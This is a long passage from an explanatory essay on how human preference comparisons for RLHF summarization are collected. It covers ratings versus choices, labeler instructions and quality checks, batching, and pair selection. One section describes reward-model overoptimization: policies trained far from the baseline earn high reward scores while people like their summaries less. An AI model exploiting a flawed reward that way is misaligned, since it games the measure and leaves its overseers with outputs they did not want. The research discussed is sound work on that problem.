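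A more recent experiment found the opposite. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained small models to score political texts for qualities such as how negative a campaign advertisement was. Models trained on as few as 1,000 pairs matched or beat much larger models that had only been given instructions, while models trained by regression needed more data. But the researchers calculated the scores for regression from people's pairwise choices instead of asking people for ratings, so the experiment compared training methods, not ways to ask people.

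### When ratings and choices disagree

If people use different standards for rating and choosing, the method affects what a model learns as well as how quickly it learns. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) argue in *Peering Through Preferences* that people do use different standards. They collected feedback on 500 pairs of responses that the language model Alpaca-7B had written to instructions. People either rated each response from 1 to 7, or saw both and said which was better or that they were equal. When the researchers converted the ratings into preferences, the results of the two methods differed for about 60% of the pairs.

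| | Choice: equal | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Response 1 rated higher** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Response 2 rated higher** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Much of this disagreement comes from ties and isn't real contradiction. In 45% of all pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a preference. Someone who thinks one response is slightly better may still give both a 5. Both methods produced a preference for 41.5% of the pairs, and they favoured opposite responses in about a third of those, or 14.2% of all pairs.

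Thirteen people did the ratings and another 13 made the choices, so a reversal might also only mean that two groups of people disagreed. Judging by the study's figures, this seems to explain most of the result. When Bansal and colleagues checked one person's choices against the majority of three others, they found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Applying the same rule to the table gives 40.6% + 45% / 2, or about 63%, so people using different methods agreed about as often as people using the same one. But the table compares two groups of three people, who should agree more often than one person does with three, so the method could still have a modest effect.

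The researchers also had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge 42,000 pairs, both by scoring each response and by comparing the two directly. Even with the same judge, when both methods gave a preference, they favoured opposite responses 38% of the time. One human example suggests how this might happen. People who saw both responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but those who saw the denser one on its own gave it a low rating, partly because it didn't follow the instructions. A direct comparison may draw attention to whatever differs most between two texts, even if other qualities matter more.

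Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and choices, and used each to select the best of 64 responses to new instructions. When people judged the results by choosing, the reward model trained on choices improved the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. The researchers conclude that each evaluation method favours the model trained on the same kind of feedback. But with 553 instructions, the 0.7-point difference is too small to mean much, so the evidence is better described as a clear win for choices when people judged by choosing and a draw when they judged by rating. The choices also cost $600 to collect, against $150 for the ratings.

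Ratings from different people can be nearly useless for detecting small differences in quality. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 conversations between Amazon Alexa users and a chatbot, which the users had rated from 1 to 5. Users gave a 5 44% of the time. An expert reviewed 50 of the conversations rated 5 and gave 27 of them a 4 or less.

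The researchers then had two experts choose between pairs of conversations. The experts preferred the lower-rated conversation in 45% of cases when the users' ratings were one point apart, which is close to chance, and in 16% when they were four points apart. These users had no training and no reason to be careful, so paid labelers should do better. But the users' ratings have the same problem as Anna's and Ben's scores, since each came from a different person with their own standards.

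When the same people use both methods, the results can be very similar. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021) recruited 130 people to judge how human-like an animated character's gestures were. Each person both rated videos and chose between them, in varying order. The two methods produced significantly correlated rankings. Choosing was slightly faster, and people agreed with each other more when choosing than when rating. But these results were averages over many people, which could hide disagreements about individual videos.

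### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Human raters vary widely in how they use a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality both by rating items from 1 to 5 and by choosing between two items. One person's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of ratings that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. Individual rankings correlated with the group's at 0.71 to 0.87 when based on ratings, and at 0.78 to 0.92 when based on choices. Annotators' habits also affected their choices. Some never declared a tie, while others did so for up to a quarter of the pairs, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group.

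Most recent tests use language models as judges, and their scores also bunch together. Licht and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 on a scale from 1 to 9. Asking models to choose between texts produced better measurements than asking them for a score.

Models offer another solution that people don't, however, because researchers can see the probability a model assigns to each possible rating. They can use the average of the ratings, weighted by these probabilities:

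score = [P(1) · 1 + P(2) · 2 + … + P(9) · 9] / [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(9)]

A model that gives 6 a probability of 0.6 and 7 a probability of 0.4 would normally answer 6, but its weighted score is 6.4. With weighted scores, rating was as good as choosing or better. That is a strong result for ratings because the correct answers came from human choices, which if anything should have favoured choosing.

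Comparing also works slightly better than scoring when language models are the judges and human ratings supply the correct answers. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash judged records of people's personal reactions to news. GPT-5.4 ordered 68.3% of pairs correctly when it rated each record from 1 to 7, and 70.1% when it compared them. On the other measures and with Gemini-3.5-Flash, comparing gained up to about 4 percentage points, though in two cases it made practically no difference.

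*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports a larger difference in consistency. Two models judged six pieces of advice for each of 300 situations. They agreed on which of two pieces was better 75% of the time when they scored each one separately, and 88% when they compared each one with a human-written answer. Agreement with human majorities rose less, from 63–69% to 73%. Two models can share a bias, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

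### When choosing is easier

Choosing is easy when one option is clearly better. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people compared how well captions matched their images, and any two of them agreed 95% of the time on average. But in many pairs, one caption was much better than the other, so almost any method would have worked. Participants in Kreutzer and colleagues' study said the hard choices were between translations that were similar, or similarly bad. Those who gave ratings had more trouble deciding how much different kinds of error should count.

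When two options are about equally good, a forced choice can suggest a difference that doesn't exist. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs of responses repeatedly. Their average scores for the two responses differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Yet when asked to compare the responses, both models picked winners, and they often picked the other response when asked again. A tie in the ratings would have been more informative than one of these choices. Repeating the question helps, because an even split of answers reveals the tie.

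Comparisons are useful because they are sensitive to small differences, but that sensitivity can also let an irrelevant detail decide the result. *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, a 2026 study of models that judge speech, found that adding a second of silence to each end of a recording barely changed one model's rating. But when that model compared the original with the longer version, its preference for the longer one fell to about 7%. Other models behaved differently or returned ties. Summary length could have a similar effect on people, since a difference that nobody would notice in one summary is obvious when two are side by side.

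Most conditions in training a summarizer favour comparisons over scores. Many people judge the summaries over several months, the policy keeps changing, and each decision is between summaries of the same text. Liang and colleagues point out that someone comparing two items doesn't have to apply a consistent standard across hundreds of others. Scores make more sense when researchers need to know whether a summary is good enough, or when many summaries have no faults to tell them apart. They are also reasonable when the same few people rate everything, since their scores are then easier to standardize.

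Neither scoring summaries nor comparing them makes it easy to weigh an invented detail against a missing one. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking labelers to describe a problem with the summary or propose a correction. Two labelers might disagree about which problem is worst, but each could still recognize that the other had found a real one.

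## How does a labeler compare two summaries?

In the 2020 study, a labeler read two summaries before seeing the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. The labeler then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. Written instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, but gave no formula for combining them. Labelers learned to weigh them from practice and the researchers' feedback, so the comparisons partly reflect the researchers' taste. The instructions and screen layout probably affect people's choices too, but few studies have measured how much, and hardly any of those used summaries.

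### Learning the researchers' standard

Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that convey the post faithfully to someone who can't read it, and they used their own judgment as the standard. They first compared many summaries themselves, but they couldn't make enough comparisons alone, so they hired labelers. They started with a few, discussed the cases where they disagreed, and then drafted instructions for a larger group.

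The labelers came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and from two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay. Of the 21 labelers who answered an optional survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and most had a university degree.

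The researchers paid labelers by the hour rather than per comparison, so labelers could not earn more by skimming. The minimum speed still gave them some reason to hurry, since a very slow and careful reader might not have got through training.

A drawback of choosing labelers who agree with the researchers is that someone who reads carefully but likes shorter summaries than the researchers do will have a low agreement rate, just like a careless reader. Stiennon and colleagues consider their own judgment an acceptable standard here because it is fairly clear what makes a good summary. That is a little optimistic, since they also describe the comparisons as difficult and subjective. For tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, they recommend hiring people from the affected groups and letting them help define good behaviour.

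### Reading the summaries before the post

Labelers worked on a website that the researchers had built for the project. Before seeing the post, they wrote a "naive interpretation" of each summary, describing what it seemed to mean by itself. Anyone who has just read the post can fill gaps in a summary without noticing them, even though the summary's intended reader could not fill them.

One pair from the study, picked at random, shows what this can reveal. In the post, a vet assistant describes a neighbourhood full of fleas that resist the usual treatments. Only Comfortis has worked on the family's dogs. The family has used it for about a year, but the vet assistant has read about severe reactions in other dogs and asks if it is safe.

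According to summary A, fleas are developing resistance to most products, including Comfortis, and the poster wants to hear from people who have used "any of the listed products". According to summary B, nothing has worked on "our fleas", Comfortis is not a long-term solution, and the poster wants information about it.

A names just one product, so someone who reads only A will wonder which others are on the list. Someone who reads only B won't learn that the poster has dogs, and may guess that Comfortis wears off. A labeler who had read the post first would already know about the other products, the dogs and the side effects, and could easily miss all three problems.

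The early reading doesn't reveal A's worst mistake, the claim that the fleas are not resistant to Comfortis. The claim is clear on its own, so a labeler can find the error only by checking it against the post. Stiennon and colleagues found the naive interpretations helpful but don't report how often writing one changed a labeler's choice.

After reading the post, the labeler marked the nine-point scale, which ran from confidence that A was better to confidence that B was better. Labelers could also express indifference. Confidence is different from the size of the gap in quality, since a labeler can be certain which of two summaries is better when they differ only by a typo. The reward model was trained only on which summary the labeler preferred, not on how confident they were. The website also had space for labelers to explain a decision or raise a concern about the question.

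### Six criteria and no formula

The instructions listed six qualities and told labelers to give more weight, in general, to those nearer the top.

| Criterion | What the labeler considers |
|---|---|
| Essence | Does the summary represent the post well? |
| Clarity | Is it easy to read, with its ideas clearly expressed? |
| Accuracy | Does it contain the same information as the post? |
| Purpose | Does it do the same job as the post, such as asking for advice? |
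| Concision | Is it short and to the point? |
| Style | Does it sound like the post? |

The instructions say that there are no "hard and fast rules" for weighing the criteria and that labelers will learn the trade-offs through practice and feedback. A strict ranking of the criteria would be simpler, but it would let a slight advantage in essence outweigh an invented fact. Fixed weights would avoid that, but labelers would have to score each quality separately, which has the same problems as ratings. The researchers would also have to decide in advance how many missing details are as bad as one false one. If they could do that reliably, they would have less need for comparisons. The criteria also overlap, since a false statement about the main point damages both accuracy and essence.

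Labelers also got a description of Reddit, a glossary of its slang, a worked comparison and some sample naive interpretations. For news articles, the researchers told them to care less about smooth sentences, because the reference summaries had started as bullet points, and less about whether a summary matched the article's intent.

Other projects define quality differently. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a review that found over 200 variations in the terms used in guidelines for human evaluation. Reward models trained on different projects' comparisons may therefore have learned different standards for a good summary.

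### The wedding-dress post

Stiennon and colleagues also include a pair of summaries on which their labelers disagreed. The source text is about a woman planning her wedding, who has an appointment on Friday to look at dresses with her future mother-in-law. Her own mother left when she was 14. She worries that trying on dresses will make her cry about not having a mother, and that this will offend her mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. The best friend she wants as maid of honour lives in another state, and her sister feels entitled to the role.

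In summary A, a bride-to-be doubts whether to try on wedding dresses and whether her bridal party can get things done. Summary B includes only that she expects to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

The researchers consider A inaccurate because the woman never says she has doubts about trying on dresses. They consider B entirely accurate but say it misses the essence of the post. Someone who read only B would not know there is a wedding. B does contain a small error, though, since the woman is not married yet and so has no mother-in-law. Neither summary mentions that her mother left, which is why she is so anxious.

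Summary B is about half as long as A and uses the woman's own phrase, so it does better on concision and style. The purpose criterion doesn't help much in choosing between them, because she writes that she isn't sure whether she wants advice or just a small rant.

A labeler going strictly down the list would favour A, which covers both of her worries. But the choice depends on how serious A's mistake is. One labeler might think that having doubts is close enough, since she says she is "super anxious" about the dresses. Another might take A to mean that she could cancel the appointment, which would mislead anyone trying to help her.

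Under the study's separate guide for rating summaries from 1 to 7, a summary with a substantial unsupported statement should get about 4 for accuracy, and one that omits an important piece of information should get about 4 for coverage. A could reasonably get the 4 for accuracy and B the 4 for coverage, so the guide doesn't determine which summary is better.

The researchers picked this pair from ten on which labelers had disagreed, because it clearly shows the trade-off between accuracy and coverage. It therefore doesn't show how common such cases are. Most comparisons in the training data had only one labeler. This pair would then have been recorded as a win for either A or B, with at most a low confidence mark to show that it was close.

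### Checking the labelers' work

Labelers mostly judged different pairs, so the researchers drew 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool to calculate how often each labeler agreed with the others. They treated this agreement rate as a crude measure of quality, since two careful people can disagree about a hard pair. They also showed labelers the cases where labelers had disagreed, and sometimes judged comparisons themselves to see how well each labeler's choices matched their own.

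The researchers kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest. Labelers could ask questions and discuss difficult comparisons in a chat room. The researchers also held office hours and occasionally made video calls to individual labelers to go through disagreements. These discussions should have cleared up misunderstandings, but they also made the judgments less independent. If labelers agree more after months of discussion, they may understand the task better, or they may just have picked up the same habits.

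A group's standards can also shift as people join or gain experience. To detect this, the researchers included comparisons between the supervised baseline and the reference summaries in most batches, and tracked how often labelers preferred each. These rates stayed roughly constant. The check would reveal a general shift toward one source, but it could miss changes that cancel out. For example, if labelers became stricter about invented facts and also more demanding about coverage, they might stop preferring the baseline in some comparisons and start preferring it in others.

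### Shorter instructions in 2019

The instructions in the 2019 study were much shorter. For Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues told labelers that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense by itself, and that a bad one includes information that isn't in the text. The news version added a warning about invented quotations. Neither version ranked the criteria or addressed copying whole sentences. The researchers also gave Scale about 100 comparisons they had made themselves, and left most of the training and checking to the company.

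Scale gave freelancers hidden test questions on which trusted labelers had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. How often a freelancer got a test question depended partly on how confident Scale was in their work.

This system was good at finding people who answered at random. But most of the correct answers came from other, trusted labelers, and Scale only sometimes compared results with the researchers' own choices. If the trusted labelers used a shortcut, freelancers who used the same shortcut would pass. The test questions also contained only summaries from the original model. As the policy changed during training, its summaries looked less like those in the tests, so an attentive freelancer could in principle have told them apart.

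Scale also had to return answers quickly, because training continued while labelers worked. The reward model might already have learned from some of a poor labeler's choices by the time Scale identified that person. Labelers were also favouring copied sentences, perhaps because these made it easy to check that a summary was accurate, and the researchers did not notice in time.

Stiennon and colleagues attribute their better data to working more closely with labelers and sending comparisons in large batches. That is plausible, but they changed several other things at the same time, including the models and the number of summaries in each question. No experiment shows how much the longer instructions, the naive interpretations or the chat room contributed.

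### How the screen affects the choice

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2025) calls the design of labeling interfaces "more of an art than a science", because researchers have rarely studied how small changes affect people's answers. Gooding and Mansoor cite work by Gooding and others (2023) in which the interface affected how often people agreed on which summary was better.

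A larger experiment used chatbot responses. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that splits two responses into short claims, each with one piece of information. It fades the less relevant claims and links similar ones, so people can see what one response includes and the other leaves out. People can still read the full text.

The researchers had 160 people each judge five pairs with this interface and five with an ordinary side-by-side layout. Participants chose the correct response 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one, but took 18 seconds longer on average with the new one. Among people who were not fully certain of their answers, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. Some participants found the extra information distracting when the comparison was simple.

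A participant's choice counted as "correct" if it matched a label in an existing dataset, and those labels came from other people's judgments. The study also used only ten conversations. Shi and colleagues say that the design is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style, which depend on the text as a whole. A Reddit summary of fewer than 48 tokens contains only a few claims, so splitting it up would probably help less. A more useful version for summaries might link each claim to the part of the post that supports it.

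Interface design and training can also change which preferences people express. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that both systematically shifted people's choices between sequences of actions, even when the underlying reward stayed the same. So when labelers agree more after training, they may have become better at seeing quality or learned which answer the researchers expect.

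*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often give answers without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever stands out. Wording, order and time pressure can affect their answers. People also interpret the same word differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another.

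Their own evidence comes from two datasets of opinions about AI responses. In one analysis, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They expect fewer problems when one response is clearly better, which is true of some pairs of summaries but not of pairs like the one about the wedding dresses.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking the same person the same question again later, rewording it, and changing the order of the options. The 2020 study's check for drift doesn't do this. It shows that the group's overall preference was stable, but many individuals could still have changed their answers if asked again.

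### Instructions and checks since 2024

Some recent projects choose labelers for their expertise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot responses. Labelers needed a relevant degree to judge answers about science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge responses in languages other than English.

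Some newer projects also ask labelers to write down their reasons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset whose annotators explained every choice during ten training tasks and 28% of their choices after that. About 9% of the training tasks were attention tests. The researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in the same text or seemed to be using AI to write their answers. In *OSReward* (2026), which covers AI agents that operate computers, three people independently judged each attempt and explained their verdicts. Experienced reviewers, who could assess the written reasons, settled the disagreements. The process took about 800 hours.

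Written reasons show what people are willing to say about a choice, which may not be what decided it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that annotators told to focus on substance mentioned style in only 5.9% of their explanations. The researchers take this as a sign that the guidance worked, but an annotator who preferred a response for its confident tone, and knew that tone wasn't supposed to count, would probably have given another reason.

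For HelpSteer3-Preference, the follow-up to that dataset, Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments of each pair of responses, from more than 6,400 people in all. Annotators could call either response slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither was valid. They had to justify their answer in 10 to 50 words. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

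The researchers then kept the three judgments of each pair that were closest together, averaged them, and discarded the pair if those three were still far apart. This removes careless answers, but it can also hide real disagreement. Suppose negative numbers favour the first response and five people answer −2, −2, −1, 2 and 2. The three closest are −2, −2 and −1, and their average of about −1.7 rounds to −2. The dataset would record the first response as "better" and would not show that two of the five people preferred the other one.

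The company that supplies the annotators may also affect their judgments. Annotators from Scale AI mostly gave firm judgments, while those from another company, Translated, more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies train people differently. But Translated's annotators also judged different material, in languages other than English, and those responses may have been closer in quality.

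*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) handles the trade-off between accuracy and other qualities in two steps. Annotators first check each response separately for minimum requirements, such as factual support and safety, and then compare the responses as a whole. If the requirement for factual support were strict, summary A of the wedding post would fail before anyone compared it with B. A strict requirement makes the decision more consistent, but here it would favour a summary that doesn't mention the wedding.

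The same project shows annotators the model's analysis of what the user wanted, along with reference notes, so that they don't have to rely on intuition. If the model has misread the request, annotators who start from its analysis may make the same mistake. Naive interpretations, by contrast, record what a person understands before anything else can influence them.

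## Which summaries are shown together, and when?

A reward model is reliable only for summaries like the ones people compared, and training keeps changing what the policy writes. Researchers therefore have to collect comparisons of the policy's newer summaries. OpenAI did this continuously in 2019 and switched to large batches in 2020, mainly because batches are easier to manage and check. Showing more than two summaries at once yields more comparisons each time a labeler reads the post. Choosing the most informative pairs could also reduce the number of labels needed, but most of the recent tests used a model in place of human labelers.

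### Why old comparisons stop being useful

Suppose labelers compare only the supervised baseline's summaries of posts like the one about the beach. Summaries that end in a question may tend to be better, because they keep the post's request for advice. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to give higher scores to summaries with questions. That does little harm until the policy starts writing summaries that contain only questions. No labeler has judged a summary like that, so the comparisons don't correct its high score.

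To test how far a policy can move from the supervised baseline before this becomes a problem, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some could move much further than others. Labelers liked the summaries better after light training but less after more training, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences.

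The distance is the KL divergence between the policy and the baseline. For each summary the policy writes, one divides its probability under the policy by its probability under the baseline and takes the logarithm, then averages the results over many summaries. One policy reached a distance of 250. The reward model was trained on comparisons involving human references, supervised models, and a few other models at a distance of 3.2 or less.

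### Where the 2020 comparisons came from

The largest group of comparisons in the 2020 data (12,779) paired a reference summary with one from an early supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters. Another 11,346 paired two samples from that model. A model that picks tokens with some randomness can write a different summary each time. For the last reward model, labelers also made 4,256 comparisons between two samples from one policy trained by reinforcement learning, and 4,037 between two samples from another such policy.

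The full list has 46 such groups, which add up to 64,709 comparisons.

| What the labeler compared | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A reference summary and a supervised model's summary | 21,484 | 33% |
| Two summaries from supervised models | 19,166 | 30% |
| At least one best-of-N summary, none from a reinforcement-learning policy | 9,379 | 14% |
| At least one summary from a reinforcement-learning policy | 14,680 | 23% |

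Best-of-N summaries are a cheap way to get candidates that are better than usual, since they require no further training. They also bring the reward model's favourites to the labelers, who can then reject any that it overrates. But they stay fairly close to the supervised model, at a distance that depends only on N:

distance = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.2 for the best of 8 and only 5.2 for the best of 512. To get summaries from further away, the researchers had to sample from trained policies. The two policies whose summaries were used in the 4,256 and 4,037 comparisons were at distances of 9.4 and 19.0. The final policies were at 18.0 for the smaller model and 14.0 for the larger, so the last reward model was trained on some summaries about as far from the baseline as those it had to score. That is reassuring, although two policies equally far from the baseline can still write quite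 differently.

Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for choosing which summaries to compare, and they think a simpler choice of sources would probably have worked. They didn't test different mixtures, so it is unclear which comparisons helped most.

### Online, offline and batched collection

Ziegler and colleagues tried both offline and online collection. In offline collection, labelers make all their comparisons before the policy is trained, using only summaries from the original model. In online collection, they judge the current policy's summaries throughout training.

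For the online version, they decided in advance how many labels they wanted by the time the policy had written its nth summary:

labels = L₀ + (L − L₀) · [1 − (1 − n/T)²]

L₀ is the number of labels collected before training, L is the final number of labels, and T is the number of summaries the policy wrote in training, which was two million. Halfway through training, the part in square brackets is 0.75, so three quarters of the new labels should have arrived. Training paused whenever the labelers fell behind. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training, each time starting from the original language model and using all the labels collected so far.

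For the two style tasks, online collection made almost no difference. With 5,000 comparisons per model, the online model beat the offline one 50% of the time on cheerfulness and 52% on vivid description. For summaries, online collection appeared to help. With 60,000 comparisons per model, labelers preferred the online model's summary for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but the 64% in the results table is the better figure because the table includes details of the test, in which three labelers voted on each of 1,024 posts.

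With 1,024 posts, the sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points, but the result is still uncertain because another training run could have produced a different model. In the same table, the model trained on 60,000 comparisons won only 40% of the time against one trained on 30,000. More data is unlikely to have made the summaries worse, so single training runs may differ by nearly as much as online and offline collection did. Ziegler and colleagues also warn that the gap in ROUGE scores between online and offline collection could be largely noise.

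Online collection was also hard to run. Labeling, reward-model training and policy training all happened together, so a bug in any one of them broke the whole process. The researchers often had to switch to offline collection to find the cause. Because they had expected to need online collection, they collected even the offline comparisons with a fast turnaround, which made labelers' work hard to check. Their test therefore measured the benefit of newer summaries, but not the benefit of the slower, more careful labeling that offline collection allows.

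Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting comparisons in batches was the best compromise. The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, and labelers then compare a large set of summaries from the new policy. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this method and called it "offline".

Batches remain common for practical reasons. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) point out in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that coordinating labelers is expensive, and that it is easier when researchers select the comparisons in advance. Researchers also don't always go through many rounds. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, that most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from policies trained by reinforcement learning.

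The strongest recent evidence for online collection comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which tested all three schedules on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with 200,000 prompts, including requests for summaries. The batched version trained a new reward model and policy after every 25,600 choices, while the online version updated both after every 64. Both did much better than offline collection. When the researchers also selected which pairs to compare, online collection needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline collection with 200,000.

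Earlier online methods tended to collapse partway through training. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. They also project a 1,000-fold saving at a million choices, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

A large reward model made all the choices in these experiments. It responds immediately and its standards never drift, so the experiments leave out the labeling problems that led OpenAI to use batches. They do show that outdated candidates can waste a lot of labels.

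### More than two summaries at once

Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four summaries at a time, which required much less reading per pair than showing two. Posts had up to 500 tokens and summaries up to 75. At those lengths, a labeler comparing two summaries would read 650 tokens to settle one pair. A labeler choosing the best of four would read 800 tokens and settle three pairs, or about 267 tokens per pair.

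A set of k summaries forms k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so four summaries, A to D, form six. If a labeler picks A as the best, then A beats B, C and D, but the order of those three remains unknown. If the labeler also picks D as the worst, only the order of B and C remains unknown. A full ranking gives the order of all six pairs.

| Labeler's task | Pairs settled | Most information possible |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two | 1 of 1 | 1 bit |
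| Choose the best of four | 3 of 6 | 2 bits |
| Choose the best and worst of four | 5 of 6 | 3.6 bits |
| Rank four | 6 of 6 | 4.6 bits |
| Rank nine | 36 of 36 | 18.5 bits |

The pairs from a ranking provide less information than the same number of separate comparisons could. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so the third pair adds nothing new. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, but they contain at most about half as much information as 36 separate choices could. They also depend on one labeler's reading of the prompt, so a single misunderstanding can affect many of them.

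Larger sets can also be used both to evaluate a policy and to collect training data. In 2019, some sets had two summaries from the original model and two from the current policy. The labelers' choices showed how often the policy's summaries beat the original model's, and the researchers could add those choices to the training data.

The 2020 study went back to showing two summaries at a time. One likely reason is that labelers had to write a naive interpretation of each summary, and writing four would have taken twice as long as writing two.

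### Choosing informative pairs

Most projects pair summaries roughly at random, which wastes some labels. If one summary of the beach post says the date took place in a cinema, nearly everyone will prefer the other, and the answer adds little information. Under the usual statistical model, the information from one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a person prefers the first summary. This is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.02 when p is 0.98. Liu and colleagues explain that, for a comparison to be informative, the two summaries must also differ substantially in the features the reward model uses.

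*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs of summaries that the reward model scores nearly equally. The scores can be close because the model lacks the data to tell which summary is better, in which case a label helps. They can also be close because the summaries are equally good, and then people will disagree about which is better however many of them are asked.

Asghari and colleagues try to separate these cases by attaching 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which makes its own prediction. They sample 16 responses to every prompt, which form 120 pairs, and select the pair on which the predictions vary most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The method ranked "positive" against "Neutral." as the most useful pair and "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." as the least useful, since the last two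 mean the same thing.

Christiano and colleagues had already used disagreement between models in their 2017 work on games and robots, and found that it sometimes made the results worse. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) replaces the group of models with an estimate of the uncertainty in the reward model's last layer. The method pairs a response that looks best with either another strong response or the one for which the outcome of the comparison is most uncertain, and a setting controls the balance between the two.

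With 1,400 comparisons of chatbot responses, the best setting predicted 59.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. With 3,500 comparisons, it predicted 63.5% correctly, compared with 54.9% for random pairs.

The second result comes from a single training run, and 63.5% is the best of five settings. Random pairing did slightly worse with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, which suggests the results are very noisy, although the test prompts differed. The best setting with 3,500 comparisons always chose a strong rival and gave no weight to uncertainty about the outcome, so the gain may have come mostly from comparing good responses with each other. The model had only 70 million parameters, and another reward model made the choices.

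*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) also describes a method that needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on datasets of human preferences. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, got their best results on small budgets with a Swiss tournament, a format from chess in which each round matches competitors with similar records.

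Many of these methods need answers from one round before they can select the next, so they are poorly suited to sending labelers a large batch. Ziegler and colleagues had already noted that selection methods designed for batches could be used, because human choices train only the reward model. Han and colleagues go further and select all the pairs before any are labeled. They generate many responses to each prompt, then choose the pairs that should best determine the parts of the model that matter for the final policy. Their method is designed for DPO, and it outperformed common ways of selecting pairs on film reviews and chatbot dialogues. Selecting pairs in advance is difficult because the best pairs to compare can depend on how good the responses are, which the labels are meant to measure.

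### Picking the best of a large set

Another common method is to generate N responses, find the best one, and pair it with the worst or with a random other response. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) studied what a reward model learns from such pairs and how large N should be.

Showing more summaries together makes differences in quality clearer. Suppose one summary beats 80% of possible candidates and another beats 40%. If each is placed in a set of four with three randomly drawn candidates, the first has a 0.8³ (0.51) probability of being the best, and the second has a 0.4³ (0.06) probability. The first is therefore eight times as likely to win, compared with twice as likely in a set of two. A reward model needs fewer examples to learn the larger difference.

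The drawback of large sets is that average summaries almost never win, so the data contain few comparisons between two of them. In a simulation, larger sets worked better when there was little data, but pairs matched them at 8,192 examples. With 131,072 examples, pairs were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than sets of eight. On real prompts, with a reward model as the judge, pairs matched larger sets but did not surpass them, and 8,192 pairs gave the same accuracy as 2,048 examples drawn from sets of 16.

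Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce. A knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N, not about log₂ N as they argue, which is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons over four rounds, so the 2,048 sets would require 30,720 comparisons, almost four times as many as the 8,192 pairs.

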